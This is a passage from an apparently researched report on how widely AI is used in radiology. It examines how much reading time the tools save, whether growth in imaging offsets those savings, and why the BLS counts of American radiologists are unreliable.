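Current evidence supports only a rough estimate that somewhere between a third and most American radiologists use AI. Two results are close to the commonly cited figure of half, but neither comes from a survey of American radiologists. KLAS counted organisations, and the 48 percent figure comes from a survey in which 94 percent of the answers came from Europe. A more precise estimate would need a survey with a clear question and a decent response rate.

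### How many scans AI touches

Insurance claims count individual services, which is closer to what we need. Researchers led by Joshua Liao looked for 23 AI services in Medicare claims from 2018 to 2023. Radiologists billed for 1,507 of them in 2018 and 53,586 in 2023, as Morton, in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, reports. ("SaaS" means software as a service, which a hospital subscribes to instead of owning.)

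Private insurance data show the same steep growth from almost nothing. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, found 335 AI services in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023. From 2018 through 2023, 8,272 of nearly 16 million eligible adults, or about 1 in 1,900, received at least one.

The figure of one patient in 1,900 understates how widely AI is used, because both teams could find only software with its own billing code. The codes that Zhang and colleagues searched for cover no tools that look for clots, brain bleeds or broken bones, so a hospital that ran such a tool on every head CT would add nothing to their count by doing so.

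One product, which estimates from a heart CT how much a narrowed artery reduces blood flow, made up 91 percent of the AI services that Medicare paid radiologists for and 75 percent of those in the private data. Radiologists did not previously have to work out this estimate by hand, so most AI billing reflects extra work and hardly any reflects time saved on reading.

Breast screening gives better data, because a programme can record whether software analysed each mammogram. In PRAIM, the German study described earlier, radiologists chose to use the AI software for a little over half of the women screened. One Danish region uses AI routinely, and hospitals in Stockholm plan to use software as a second reader. British evidence still comes mainly from studies, such as the one in Aberdeen.

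PRAIM also shows why "touches" needs a definition. The software analysed roughly 260,000 women's mammograms in the AI group, tagged 59 percent of them as normal, and raised a safety alert on fewer than 2 percent. A hospital could truthfully base its rate of AI use on any of these counts. To estimate hours, we should count the studies on which the software could change how long the radiologist takes, and use a time saving measured on those same studies.

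The arithmetic is then a multiplication:

share of reading time saved = share of radiologists using the tool × share of their studies it touches × time saved on each

Suppose half of radiologists use a tool on a tenth of their studies, and it saves 15 percent of the time on each. The total time saved on studies by all radiologists is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.15, or 0.75 percent. The table shows how this changes if more radiologists use the tool or if they use it on more of their studies.

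| Radiologists using it | Studies it touches | Time saved on each | Total reading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 0.75% |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 15% | 8.1% |

Raising the share of radiologists who use the tool from the often-quoted 50 percent to the ACR's 90 percent adds less than one point. Raising the share of studies they use it on from 10 to 60 percent adds nearly four points, even if no more radiologists start using it. Yet nearly all the surveys measure the share of radiologists (the first column).

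The calculation assumes that studies read with AI take as long to read as the others. If they were X-rays that took a third of the average time, the 0.75 percent would fall to about 0.25 percent. The calculation also covers only reading, which takes about half of a radiologist's day, so 0.75 percent of reading time is less than 0.4 percent of working time, or under two minutes in an eight-hour day.

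The last factor can also be zero. Prashant Warier, who founded Qure.ai, told Issue Number One that his company's tools are "more about early diagnosis than reducing workload". Every hospital could adopt software like this without saving radiologists any time.

### What slows use

Cost is the barrier to using AI named most often in most surveys. Half of the respondents to Zanardo and colleagues' survey named cost or lack of budget, and only 9 percent knew of a dedicated AI budget in their department. In the Netherlands, 15 of the 33 organisations that replied in 2022 named money as a barrier, 14 named connecting the software to their computer systems, and nine named too little validation.

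American hospitals usually have to pay for the software themselves because insurers rarely cover it separately. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* lists only two machine-learning algorithms with a permanent billing code, one for retinal photographs and one for the heart measurement described above. A code doesn't guarantee payment either, and in 2023 Medicare paid for 32 percent of the AI services that radiologists billed.

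Without a separate payment for using a tool, a hospital has to recover the price some other way. If the tool costs $50,000 a year (an invented price) and a radiologist's time costs $250 an hour, the tool would have to save 200 hours a year to break even, or 72 seconds on each of 10,000 scans. A triage tool would almost never save that much time.

Some evidence suggests that payment affects which tools hospitals choose. In 2020 the most common use of AI among American radiologists was mammography, while Dutch hospitals mostly used it for lung nodules, strokes and bone age. Van Leeuwen and colleagues attribute the difference to American insurers, who had been paying for computer-aided detection on mammograms since the start of the century.

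Integration problems come up wherever a tool goes into daily use, as with the faulty connection in Aberdeen. Even when the connection works, a result that opens in a separate window takes the radiologist a few extra seconds per scan, which can cancel out a small time saving. Some hospitals now buy a platform, a single connection that serves many tools. Four Dutch organisations had one in 2022, and 47 percent of the organisations KLAS interviewed were considering one.

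Hospitals also have to test the software on their own patients, since accuracy can vary from one site to the next. This is slow for uncommon findings. If 1 percent of head CTs show a bleed, a hospital needs about 10,000 scans to collect 100 bleeds, and somebody has to confirm each one. The American College of Radiology has tried to share this work among hospitals through a registry called Assess-AI, which lets a site compare its results with those of others using AI for the same purpose, according to the college's *First practice parameter for imaging AI*. The college's members adopted its first formal standard for imaging AI in 2026.

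Many radiologists have found the tools less accurate than they hoped. In the American College of Radiology's (ACR's) 2024 survey, as reported by Issue Number One, 70 percent of respondents had a positive view of AI tools, but only 46 percent said the tools' overall accuracy met expectations. The ACR's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics* says the first generation of products "often fell short of the marketing hype". By 2022, six Dutch radiology departments had stopped using a total of seven products, some for lack of money and some because of disappointing results.

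Adopting a tool may not reduce radiologists' workload, which makes a hospital's next purchase harder to justify. In an earlier European survey, 70 percent of the users who answered saw no reduction in workload and 23 percent saw a significant reduction, according to the European Society of Radiology's *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists' practical experience with AI*. In the British census, report drafting reduced workload more often than any other radiology use, but only 24 percent of departments reported a reduction from it.

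### Practices built around AI

A few organisations have gone further than buying a tool for one finding. Northwestern, the Chicago hospital group with the 15 percent gain on X-rays reported earlier, developed its own system, which drafts a report for every image. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025) describes a second program that checks the drafts for life-threatening findings and compares them with the patient's records. A system that drafts every report solves the problem of coverage, at least for X-rays.

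Using an AI tool on every scan in one modality still saves only a modest share of a radiologist's working hours. A radiologist who reads X-rays 15 percent more efficiently spends about 13 percent less time on each one. If X-rays take a quarter of reading time, and reading takes half of the day, the saving is 1.6 percent of working hours. To save much more, the tool would have to produce similar gains on CT and MRI.

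Commercial versions are arriving quickly. MedImaging International's *Ambient AI Reporting Platform Streamlines Radiology Reporting* (2026) reports that Mosaic Clinical Technologies, an offshoot of the largest US radiology group, launched software in June 2026 that writes the report while the radiologist looks at the scan. A group that size could quickly give the software to many radiologists. It could also publish reading times from before and after the software was introduced, which would be far more useful than a launch announcement.

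Efficiency claims for such products need checking. A physician named Chang told Hardner (2026) that if Rad AI's reporting software saved radiologists an hour a day, it could raise productivity by "up to 25% or more". Doing eight hours of work in seven is a gain of only 14 percent. The gain would be 25 percent if the software cut a radiologist's daily reading time from five hours to four and the radiologist used the spare hour to read more scans. The figure could therefore be a fair estimate of extra scans read, but it overstates the effect on the whole job, and the hour saved is itself an assumption.

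Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and describes himself as an AI optimist, says AI has so far added to his work. "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI," he told Issue Number One, citing false positives and invented findings that he has to check. Neither his account nor Chang's is a timing study, but Moriarity was describing tools he already uses, while Chang was describing what would happen if the software saved an hour.

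## Combine the evidence into an estimate of hours, and compare it with demand

Langlotz estimates that AI could cut radiologists' hours by 33 percent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. If every hospital adopted the tools and they worked as he assumes, imaging would have to grow by more than 8 percent a year to keep total hours from falling. American imaging did not grow that fast even in the boom of the early 2000s, so his central estimate doesn't support his reasoning that radiologists are unlikely to lose their jobs because growth in imaging will more than make up for the cut. Total hours may well rise, mainly because hospitals will probably adopt only some of the tools.

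### How the model works

Langlotz starts from the breakdown of radiologists' time given earlier, in which two thirds goes to performing and interpreting studies. He counts 15 applications of AI, although his table names only 12 products. For each application, he estimates how much it would change the time a task takes, and adds a low and a high value. Where he finds no published evidence, he uses his own judgement.

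He then multiplies the effects. Suppose software clears 40 percent of X-rays by itself and report drafting saves 20 percent of the time on each of the rest. The time left is 0.60 × 0.80, or 48 percent. Adding the two savings would leave 40 percent, which is too low because it counts drafting time saved on X-rays that no radiologist reads.

The table rebuilds his central case for three modalities. Each number is the share of time left after one effect, so 0.80 means the task takes 20 percent less time.

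| Effect of AI | X-ray | CT | Mammography | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer scans ordered | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | Mixed results, so judgement |
| Software reads alone | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Studies of how many X-rays and mammograms software could clear; judgement for CT |
| Report drafting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | A 15 percent gain measured on X-rays; judgement for the rest |
| Summary of the patient's history | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Judgement |
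| Detection | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Weak evidence on chest X-rays, none for the rest |
| Triage | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Slight evidence that sorting cases helps |
| Diagnosis support | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Judgement |
| Extra findings to check | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 | Judgement |
| Time left | 45% | 74% | 38% | |

The figure for MRI is about 72 percent, close to that for CT. Tasks outside reading add a smaller saving, about 6 percent of the working day. In the model, choosing protocols takes 60 percent less time, and most kinds of communication take 30 to 50 percent less.

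The other 27 of the 33 percentage points must come from interpretation, so interpretation takes about 40 percent less time. That would happen if radiologists spent 35 percent of their reading time on X-rays, 10 percent on mammograms and 55 percent on everything else.

### How much of the saving rests on measurement

Most of the estimated time saving on CT comes from AI drafting of reports. Without drafting, a CT scan would still take 92 percent of the radiologist time it takes today. But the drafting figure for CT is extrapolated from X-rays, not measured on CT, which makes up much of radiologists' work.

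For X-rays and mammograms, the largest effect comes from software that reads them without a radiologist. Langlotz takes the top of the published range as his central value for both types of exam. If the time saving for X-rays is 28 percent, as estimated earlier, rather than his 40 percent, X-rays would take about 54 percent of today's time instead of 45 percent.

The rules could also block autonomous reading altogether. If we remove it from the model, each of the three modalities takes about three quarters of today's time, and the total saving falls from 33 to about 23 percent. If we remove report drafting too, the saving falls to about 10 percent. So roughly two thirds of the projected saving depends on autonomous reading and report drafting, and the FDA does not appear to have authorised products of either kind for general use in the form we model.

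The estimated saving also depends on the weight given to reading. About 17 of the 66.7 points seem to be other work, such as procedures and supervising scans. If AI didn't help with that work, the saving would be about 26 percent, or 19 percent without autonomous reading.

Langlotz also assumes that the effects are independent, but they probably overlap. Once software has cleared the easy X-rays, the rest are harder, and a draft report may save less time on them. The estimates for a detection tool and a drafting tool may also both include the same saving in search time. He leaves out the time radiologists would spend monitoring the software, too.

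Setting every assumption to its most favourable value gives almost exactly the 49 percent at the top of his range, and setting every one to its least favourable gives close to the 14 percent at the bottom, so the range is not a margin of error. It is wide in the sense that all the assumptions are unlikely to turn out badly together. But even the low end assumes that software takes 30 percent of X-rays and mammograms off radiologists' lists. If regulators allowed no autonomous reading and everything else also went badly, the saving would be only about 4 percent, and CT scans would take slightly longer to read because radiologists would have to deal with false marks and extra findings.

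### The break-even test

Write *s* for the fraction of hours that AI saves on a fixed amount of work, and *g* for the growth in imaging over the same period. Then:

hours afterwards = hours now × (1 − s) × (1 + g)

Total hours stay the same when 1 + g equals 1 ÷ (1 − s), so the break-even growth is:

g = 1 ÷ (1 − s) − 1

With a saving of 33 percent, each scan takes 67 percent as long as before. The number of scans therefore has to grow by 49 percent (1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.49) before radiologists are as busy as they were.

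| Version of the model | Hours saved | Break-even growth over five years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 14% | 16% | 3.1% |
| No autonomous reading, and no help with procedures or supervision | 19% | 23% | 4.3% |
| No autonomous reading | 23% | 30% | 5.4% |
| Central case | 33% | 49% | 8.3% |
| High end of the range | 49% | 96% | 14.4% |

Langlotz supports his claim about demand by noting that the volume of cross-sectional imaging has nearly doubled in a decade. Doubling in ten years means growth of 7.2 percent a year, or 41 percent in five years. Multiplying 1.41 by 0.67 gives 0.95, so radiologists would work about 5 percent fewer hours in total.

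That calculation still favors his claim, because it assumes every kind of imaging doubles. Doubling in a decade would exceed CT's break-even rate of about 6.3 percent a year, but to break even, X-rays would have to grow by more than 17 percent a year and mammograms by 21 percent. Using the split above, if CT, MRI and the other modalities doubled in ten years while X-rays and mammograms stayed level, the time spent reading would be about 24 percent lower after five years.

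The formula also scales all of a radiologist's hours with the number of scans, but the time spent on some meetings and teaching doesn't grow with it. If the 6.8 percent of time that he labels "other" stayed fixed, the break-even growth in the central case would rise from 49 to about 55 percent.

His conclusion about jobs could still be right, because a fall in the hours needed doesn't mean there are too many radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortage of consultant radiologists in the UK at 32 percent. If the American estimate applied there, a 33 percent cut in the hours needed would just about close the gap. The college has an interest in showing a large shortage, but radiologists in many places clearly have a backlog to work through.

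### What partial adoption does

Langlotz says his projection is probably the upper end of a range, because hospitals will introduce the tools in stages and few are likely to buy them all. If the tools reach only a fraction *a* of the work, the saving becomes a × s, and the break-even growth falls. At half adoption, a 33 percent saving falls to 16.5 percent, and imaging has to grow by only 3.7 percent a year to offset it.

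The table shows the change in total hours after five years if the tools save 33 percent wherever radiologists use them.

| Growth in imaging per year | Tools reach a quarter of the work | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +1% | −8% | −26% |
| 4% | +12% | +2% | −18% |
| 6% | +23% | +12% | −10% |
| 9% | +41% | +28% | +3% |

Adoption today is probably lower than in the first column. In the earlier example, where half of radiologists used a tool on a tenth of their studies, AI reached 5 percent of the work. Growth in demand of about 0.3 percent a year would offset the time saved. The British census is consistent with such a small effect, since nearly three quarters of the departments that use AI to help interpret images told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had no effect on their workload.

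Adoption also saves time only once, while imaging can grow every year. If imaging grew by 4 percent a year and every hospital had the full set of tools after five years, total hours would then be 18 percent lower. If the tools stopped improving at that point, hours would return to their starting level about five years later.

### How fast imaging is growing

How much demand has grown depends a great deal on what people count. The hospital study behind the "near doubling", by Tina Shiang and colleagues, followed adult inpatients at one 866-bed academic hospital in the north-eastern United States from 2012 to 2023. According to AuntMinnie's *Is more reliance on advanced imaging leading to higher workloads?*, the number of exams rose from 102,025 to 118,991, or about 17 percent in 11 years. Physician work, measured in relative value units (RVUs), rose by 81 percent for CT and 91 percent for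 MRI.

The number of scans can be worked out from the study's counts of exams per admission, which were adjusted for how ill the patients were. Total exams per adjusted admission fell from 1.68 to 1.35, which implies that adjusted admissions rose by about 45 percent. CT exams per adjusted admission rose by 19 percent, so the number of CT exams rose by roughly 73 percent, or 5 percent a year. "Near doubling" is a fair, slightly generous description of CT and MRI at this hospital, but not of imaging as a whole, because physicians were replacing X-rays and ultrasound with CT and MRI.

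National figures are mostly lower. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, publishes yearly counts in its *Report to the Congress* (2026). Imaging services per patient in traditional Medicare grew by 0.9 percent a year from 2019 to 2023, a period that includes the pandemic, and by 3.3 percent in 2024. An X-ray and an MRI each count as one service. Imaging payments per patient, which also reflect a shift to more complex scans, grew by 4.0 percent in 2024.

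CT use in the United States has grown surprisingly slowly over the long run, by about 1.5 to 2 percent a year. AuntMinnie's *CT exams show 8% annualized growth rate* reports a market survey's estimate of 62 million CT procedures in 2006, up from 50.1 million in 2003. *As CT utilization ramps up, OEMs share their market strategies* (Stephens, 2026) puts the current number above 90 million, which it describes as nearly a third more than in the mid-2000s. The two sources must start from different baselines, so the growth rate is given as a range.

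Some recent figures are much higher. AuntMinnie reports that American CT volumes rose 9.1 percent from 2022 to 2023, but that figure comes from a survey of 313 radiology administrators and technicians in July and August 2023 (Korstjens, *IMV*), so part of that year was still a forecast. AuntMinnie's *IMV PET procedure volumes continue strong growth trend* reports that PET use rose 12.2 percent in 2024, though PET is a small part of radiologists' work.

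Growth in imaging in Britain is closer to the break-even rates. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025) counts 49.9 million imaging tests in the year to March 2025, 5.9 percent more than the year before. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that complex imaging in the UK as a whole grew by 5.9 percent a year over five years and by 9 percent in the latest year. Continued growth of 9 percent a year would offset even the central estimate of the saving at full adoption. Growth at the five-year average would offset a saving of 23 percent, but not the central estimate.

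### Why people have more scans

In American health systems in 2016, people aged 65 or over had 428 CT scans per 1,000 people a year, against 134 for younger adults, according to figures reproduced in *Long-term trends and projections of CT and MRI utilization* (Aguzzi, Iaccarino and colleagues, 2026). In all nine countries the paper studied, CT rates rose with the share of older people, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. The periods in the table also run to 2050, so the calculation seems to include projected CT rates, which rise in a straight line by construction.

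Ageing and population growth explain only a small part of the recent increase in imaging. *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Drake and colleagues, 2025) uses insurance data to estimate how much imaging Americans would use if each age group kept using it at current rates. It projects 17 to 27 percent more imaging in 2055 than in 2023, depending on the type of imaging, or 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year. Population growth accounts for at least 73 percent of the projected increase and ageing for the rest.

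If recent trends in use per person continued until 2030, the range for 2055 would widen to between 6 percent less and 45 percent more. The highest figure is still below the 49 percent that would offset the central estimate, and it covers 32 years instead of five. The trends come from 2018 to 2022, when the pandemic disrupted imaging, so they may well be too low. The same institute projects that the number of radiologists will grow at a comparable rate.

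Most of the recent growth must therefore come from physicians ordering more scans for similar patients. This is clearest in emergency departments, where CT use has nearly doubled since 2013 because of more scans per visit rather than more patients, according to Applied Radiology's *CT Imaging Use in U.S. Emergency Departments Nearly Doubles* (2025). Radiology Business reports that imaging per emergency visit at one large trauma centre rose over eight years by 5.5 percent for X-ray, 35.5 percent for CT and 56.3 percent for MRI.

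New treatments explain some of this. Surgeons can now remove a clot from a brain artery after a stroke, but they have to find it quickly, so hospitals scan the blood vessels of many more patients. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the number of these CT scans per emergency visit more than doubled between 2016 and 2025. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists complains that the health service keeps adding scans to its clinical guidelines without checking whether there are enough radiologists to read them.

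Other causes have less to do with medical need. Radiology Business' *Radiologists' inpatient workload increases significantly despite dip in disease severity* lists several that Shiang's team suggested, including physicians' fear of lawsuits and the growing number of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who may order more scans than physicians do.

Health systems could probably reverse some of this growth. Jing, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage*, cite a review whose median estimate of unnecessary imaging was 11 percent, and other studies that put it at 20 to 50 percent. They hope AI will help physicians order fewer of these scans. Langlotz assumes a reduction of only 3 percent, because earlier software that advised physicians on orders had mixed results.

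### Does faster reading create more scans?

The break-even test treats growth in imaging as separate from AI, but Hinton now argues that faster reading could itself lead to more scans. Economists call this the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving, and radiology has a good precedent for it.

In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital image archives, known as PACS. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital then rose 27 percent for X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year, so a CT scan took them about half as long. For emergency department patients who had gone home, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. No radiologists were laid off, and imaging per insured American rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

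The saving on CT was about twice what Langlotz expects from AI, and radiologists still kept busy. That is a strong reason not to assume that faster reading leads to fewer radiologists. It is weaker evidence that faster reading caused the growth, because scanners also became much faster in those years and hospitals were buying more of them. Emergency physicians could order a whole-body CT for an injured patient partly because the scan itself had become quick.

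The later slowdown in CT growth also counts against a lasting effect. Growth fell from about 7 percent a year between 2003 and 2006 to the long-run 2 percent, even though hospitals kept their digital archives. Payment cuts and worry about radiation may explain part of the slowdown. Still, if digital reading did raise demand, it seems to have done so once rather than every year.

Reports have become slower in recent years, which makes it possible to check whether delays reduce demand. American imaging reports took 177 percent longer to arrive in 2024 than in 2014, and nearly all the increase came after 2021, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*. Yet imaging per Medicare patient grew faster in 2024 than in the years before, which suggests that reading speed does not strongly control demand. Physicians seem to order the scans they need even if the report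 will be late. The effect of speed may be greater in emergency departments, where staff sometimes use a quick CT to free a bed.

Demand would also have to respond strongly to offset the saved time in full. Suppose the radiologist's time makes up a fifth of the cost of a scan, and the scanner, the building and the technologist make up the rest. Cutting that time by a third lowers the cost of a scan by less than 7 percent. For volume to rise by 49 percent, each 1 percent fall in cost would have to increase the number of scans by about 6 or 7 percent. Demand for health care is rarely anywhere near that sensitive to price, especially when an insurer pays.

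Radiologists could also respond by taking on more work, since faster reading raises what they earn per hour. MedPAC cites a study in which a 10 percent rise in Medicare's payment rates led physicians aged 40 to 55 to bill 4.4 percent more RVUs. If radiologists reacted to AI in the same way, the extra work would offset a bit less than half of the saving. The analogy is loose because radiologists mostly read scans that other physicians order.

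Several readers who commented on the forecasts by Beger and colleagues argued that digital archives and speech recognition had both led to more scans instead of more free time. But speech recognition mainly replaced the typists who transcribed reports, and it left radiologists to correct their own text. Reports could be finished sooner without saving the radiologist any time, so speech recognition is a poor guide to the effects of software that shortens the reading itself.

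AI could create work more directly by flagging possible abnormalities that lead to more tests. Works in Progress reports that in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that used older computer-aided detection software for mammograms did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancers. Newer tools are more accurate, but those that look for unsuspected disease on routine CTs will still lead to extra follow-up scans.

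### Three forecasts for 2035

In Beger and colleagues, three people separately wrote job descriptions for a radiologist in 2035. Jan Beger works for the scanner maker GE HealthCare, and Amine Korchi and Christoph Agten are radiologists. All three expect software to handle most routine reading while radiologists remain accountable for the results, but they disagree about how many radiologists there will be because they differ on how demand will respond.

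Korchi expects more, because he forecasts that AI will get new information out of scans, such as early signs of disease and estimates of a patient's future risk, which will give physicians more reasons to order them. He expects radiologists to put the time they save into complex cases and into advising colleagues and patients. The best evidence for this view is that radiologists didn't lose jobs when digital archives made them much more productive. The evidence on emergency CT also shows that physicians keep finding new uses for scans, well beyond what ageing explains.

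Beger expects fewer radiologists. He argues that automation has reduced the number of workers needed per unit of output wherever companies have used it on a large scale, and sees no structural reason for radiology to be different. The remaining radiologists would be paid more but have a harder job, since the software would leave them the ambiguous cases. The figures on demand support his argument, because population growth and ageing add less than 1 percent a year, and the rest of the growth depends on choices that insurers and governments could restrict. He expects regulation and payment rules to slow the change, so he uses 2035 to indicate where the field is heading rather than as a firm date.

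By the break-even formula, if AI saves 33 percent of hours by 2035, imaging has to grow by about 4.5 percent a year from 2026 for Korchi to be right. If AI saves 49 percent, imaging has to grow by nearly 8 percent a year. Growth of 4.5 percent is plausible on British trends but well above the American long-run rate for CT. Growth of nearly 8 percent would need something like Korchi's new uses on a very large scale. Partial adoption would also keep radiologists busy, though not for the reason he gives.

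Agten expects the profession to split into three tiers. A small group of specialists would handle the hardest cases, oversee the software, and earn a lot. A second group would do procedures and ultrasound, which software can't physically perform. The third and largest group would work remotely, checking AI reports at high volume for little more than a resident's pay.

This forecast could come true even if total demand for radiologists fell only a little, as long as too many radiologists competed for the remaining routine work and few could move into the better jobs. Half of American radiologists no longer do any procedures, which suggests that moving would be difficult. An average figure for hours, like Langlotz's, could stay level while pay for routine reading fell sharply.

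Critics of Agten's forecast told Beger and colleagues that European rules requiring a radiologist to sign off would prevent such a tier. This is only partly convincing, because a radiologist who signs 300 AI drafts a day still meets that requirement. Beger's radiologist, who validates drafts, differs from Agten's auditor mostly in time spent looking at the scan.

Agten's forecast depends more on whether checking AI reports is easier than reading scans. If the software is so reliable that a quick look is enough, hospitals could hire less experienced physicians to do the checking and pay them less. If its mistakes are rare but hard to spot, checking properly means searching the whole scan, which takes the same skill as reading it and nearly as much time. The experiments described earlier favour the second possibility for today's tools, since radiologists often missed the AI's mistakes. In that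 case checking wouldn't become a low-paid job, but it wouldn't save many hours either.

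## Count radiologists in the labour statistics

The US government's main survey of jobs counted 31,960 radiologists in May 2023 and 26,290 a year later. This drop of nearly a fifth is very probably a measurement error rather than a loss of jobs to AI. Other records put the number of American radiologists at about 37,000 and show slow growth, although none of them could reveal an effect as small as the one AI has probably had so far.

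### What each source counts

The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey asks employers how many people they have in each occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the latest count, 26,770 radiologists in May 2025. OEWS leaves out the self-employed and the partners in unincorporated firms. These exclusions lower the count, but they cover only some of the many radiologists who own a share of their practice, because owners who draw a salary from an incorporated practice count as employees.

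BLS also publishes employment projections, which start from the survey and add the self-employed. Its *Physicians and Surgeons* lists 28,700 radiologist jobs in 2025, about 1,900 more than the survey. Both sources count jobs, so a radiologist on two payrolls is counted twice.

The American Medical Association (AMA) keeps a registry of individual physicians. The AMA counted 36,341 radiologists whose main activity was patient care in 2015 and 37,068 in 2019, according to figures reproduced in a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics study by Michael Handel.

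The fourth source is Medicare. In 2023, 37,482 radiologists were enrolled to treat its patients, according to HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025). *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, by Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, uses the clinician files Medicare published from 2014 to 2023. An enrolment list counts each person once, whether they work full time or one day a week, and it misses radiologists who treat no Medicare patients.

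Medicare billing claims are better for studying what radiologists do than for counting them. The study of interventional work described earlier covered 46,533 radiologists from 2008 to 2023, so the total presumably includes many who retired before 2023 and others who started after 2008.

| Source | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
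| AMA registry | 36,341 | 36,493 | 36,822 | 37,218 | 37,068 | | | | |
| Medicare enrolment | | | | | | | 37,482 | | |
| OEWS (employees) | | | | | | 29,250 | 31,960 | 26,290 | 26,770 |
| BLS projections (with self-employed) | | | | | | | | 28,200 | 28,700 |

The OEWS row can't go back to 2015. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the survey's estimates for May 2012 to May 2018 used the 2010 federal occupation codes, which had no separate code for radiologists. So the survey can't show how many radiologists there were when Hinton made his forecast. Comparing the AMA figure for 2015 with the OEWS figure for 2025 would show a fall of 26 percent, but nearly all of it would come from switching sources.

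### Why the BLS counts are so low

The BLS figure for 2025 includes the self-employed, but it is still almost 9,000 below the Medicare figure for 2023. Missing owners therefore can't be the main explanation for the gap, unless BLS has badly underestimated how many there are.

Classification is a more likely cause. BLS counts 862,800 physicians and surgeons in 2025, within 1 percent of the 870,264 physicians in patient care that the AMA counted in 2019, but its count of radiologists is 23 percent below the AMA's. BLS therefore seems to count most physicians but put many radiologists under another heading, most likely "physicians, all other", which has 367,400 jobs, or 43 percent of the total. Hospitals that report their doctors without specialties would probably add to that group. If radiologists made up the same share of physicians in the BLS data as in the AMA registry (4.26 percent), BLS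 would count about 36,800 of them. The comparison is rough because the two totals are six years apart.

The survey also seems to count some trainees. In the May 2023 data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a tenth of radiologists earned less than $79,760, which looks like a resident's salary. If the survey includes residents, the number of fully qualified radiologists it misses is even larger than the gap.

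### Was the 2024 drop real?

The May 2024 table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) confirms the count of 26,290. To judge the drop, we need to know how far each estimate could be off by chance. For many estimates, BLS publishes a relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the estimate (Bureau of Labor Statistics). For radiologists in May 2023 it was 5.2 percent, which makes the standard error about 1,660 and the 95 percent confidence interval roughly 28,700 to 35,200.

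The 2024 table has no error for radiologists. In May 2022 it was 6.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so it is reasonable to assume that the 2024 error was between 5.2 and 6.3 percent, or about 1,370 to 1,660 radiologists. For two independent estimates, the standard error of the difference is:

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

This gives a standard error for the change of between 2,150 and 2,350. The drop of 5,670 is about two and a half times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap that big only once or twice in a hundred times. The drop would fall within the usual 95 percent limits only if the 2024 error were at least about 9 percent.

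So the drop is larger than sampling error would normally produce, but there are good reasons to think that it still isn't real.

The BLS survey's estimates change slowly by design, because each one pools six half-yearly panels of employers collected over three years. The 2023 and 2024 estimates therefore share four of their six panels. If BLS simply averaged the panels, the estimate could have fallen by 5,670 only if the two new panels showed, on average, about 17,000 fewer radiologists than the two they replaced. More than half of the profession would have had to disappear in three years. BLS uses a statistical model rather than a plain average, so the 17,000 is only a rough guide, but no plausible change in hiring comes close.

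The survey's estimates for other medical specialties also vary widely from year to year. Between May 2024 and May 2025 the estimated number of ophthalmologists fell by 26 percent, from 12,110 to 8,950, and the estimated number of neurologists rose by 38 percent, from 7,700 to 10,590. It is implausible that a quarter of American ophthalmologists stopped work that year. With about 830 occupations in the survey, chance alone will produce dozens of statistically significant changes each year, and people notice the ones that fit a story about AI.

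The local figures are even less stable. Between May 2022 and May 2023 the count for the Chicago area fell from 1,530 to 820, while Boston's rose from 1,760 to 2,660. In 2023 the survey counted more radiologists in Massachusetts than in California, which has more than five times as many people. Most likely, a few large employers entered or left the sample, or changed how they labelled their physicians. The standard error doesn't capture labelling errors.

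The largest one-year fall in the AMA series between 2000 and 2019 was 352 radiologists, about 1 percent. The survey's 2024 drop of 5,670 is 16 times as large. The Medicare figures end in 2023, so they don't cover that drop, but a real loss of that size would have removed 15 percent of the radiologists enrolled in Medicare in 2023.

Changes in practice ownership don't explain the drop either. Imaging Technology News reports a Neiman Institute study of practices through 2023, in which the number of radiologists fell by 12.8 percent in radiology-only practices and rose by 47 percent in multispecialty practices. Partners who sell a small practice and join a large group often become employees, which would bring them into the survey and raise its count.

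The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that this pooling "limits the usefulness of OEWS data for time series analysis". The safest comparison is between estimates at least three years apart, because they share no panels. From May 2022 to May 2025 the count fell from 29,250 to 26,770, or 8 percent. If the 2025 estimate is about as precise as the earlier ones, that fall is about one standard error, so we can't distinguish it from no change. The 9 percent rise from 2022 to 2023 could also be sampling error, so it isn't proof that AI creates work for radiologists.

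Even between estimates that share no panels, the survey could reliably detect only a change of at least about 4,800 radiologists, or 17 percent. In the earlier example, AI applied to 5 percent of radiologists' work. If it saved a third of the time spent on that work and demand stayed the same, hospitals would need about 1.7 percent fewer radiologists, or roughly 500 on the BLS count. The survey would have to be ten times more precise to detect a change that small.

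### Compare radiologists with other health workers

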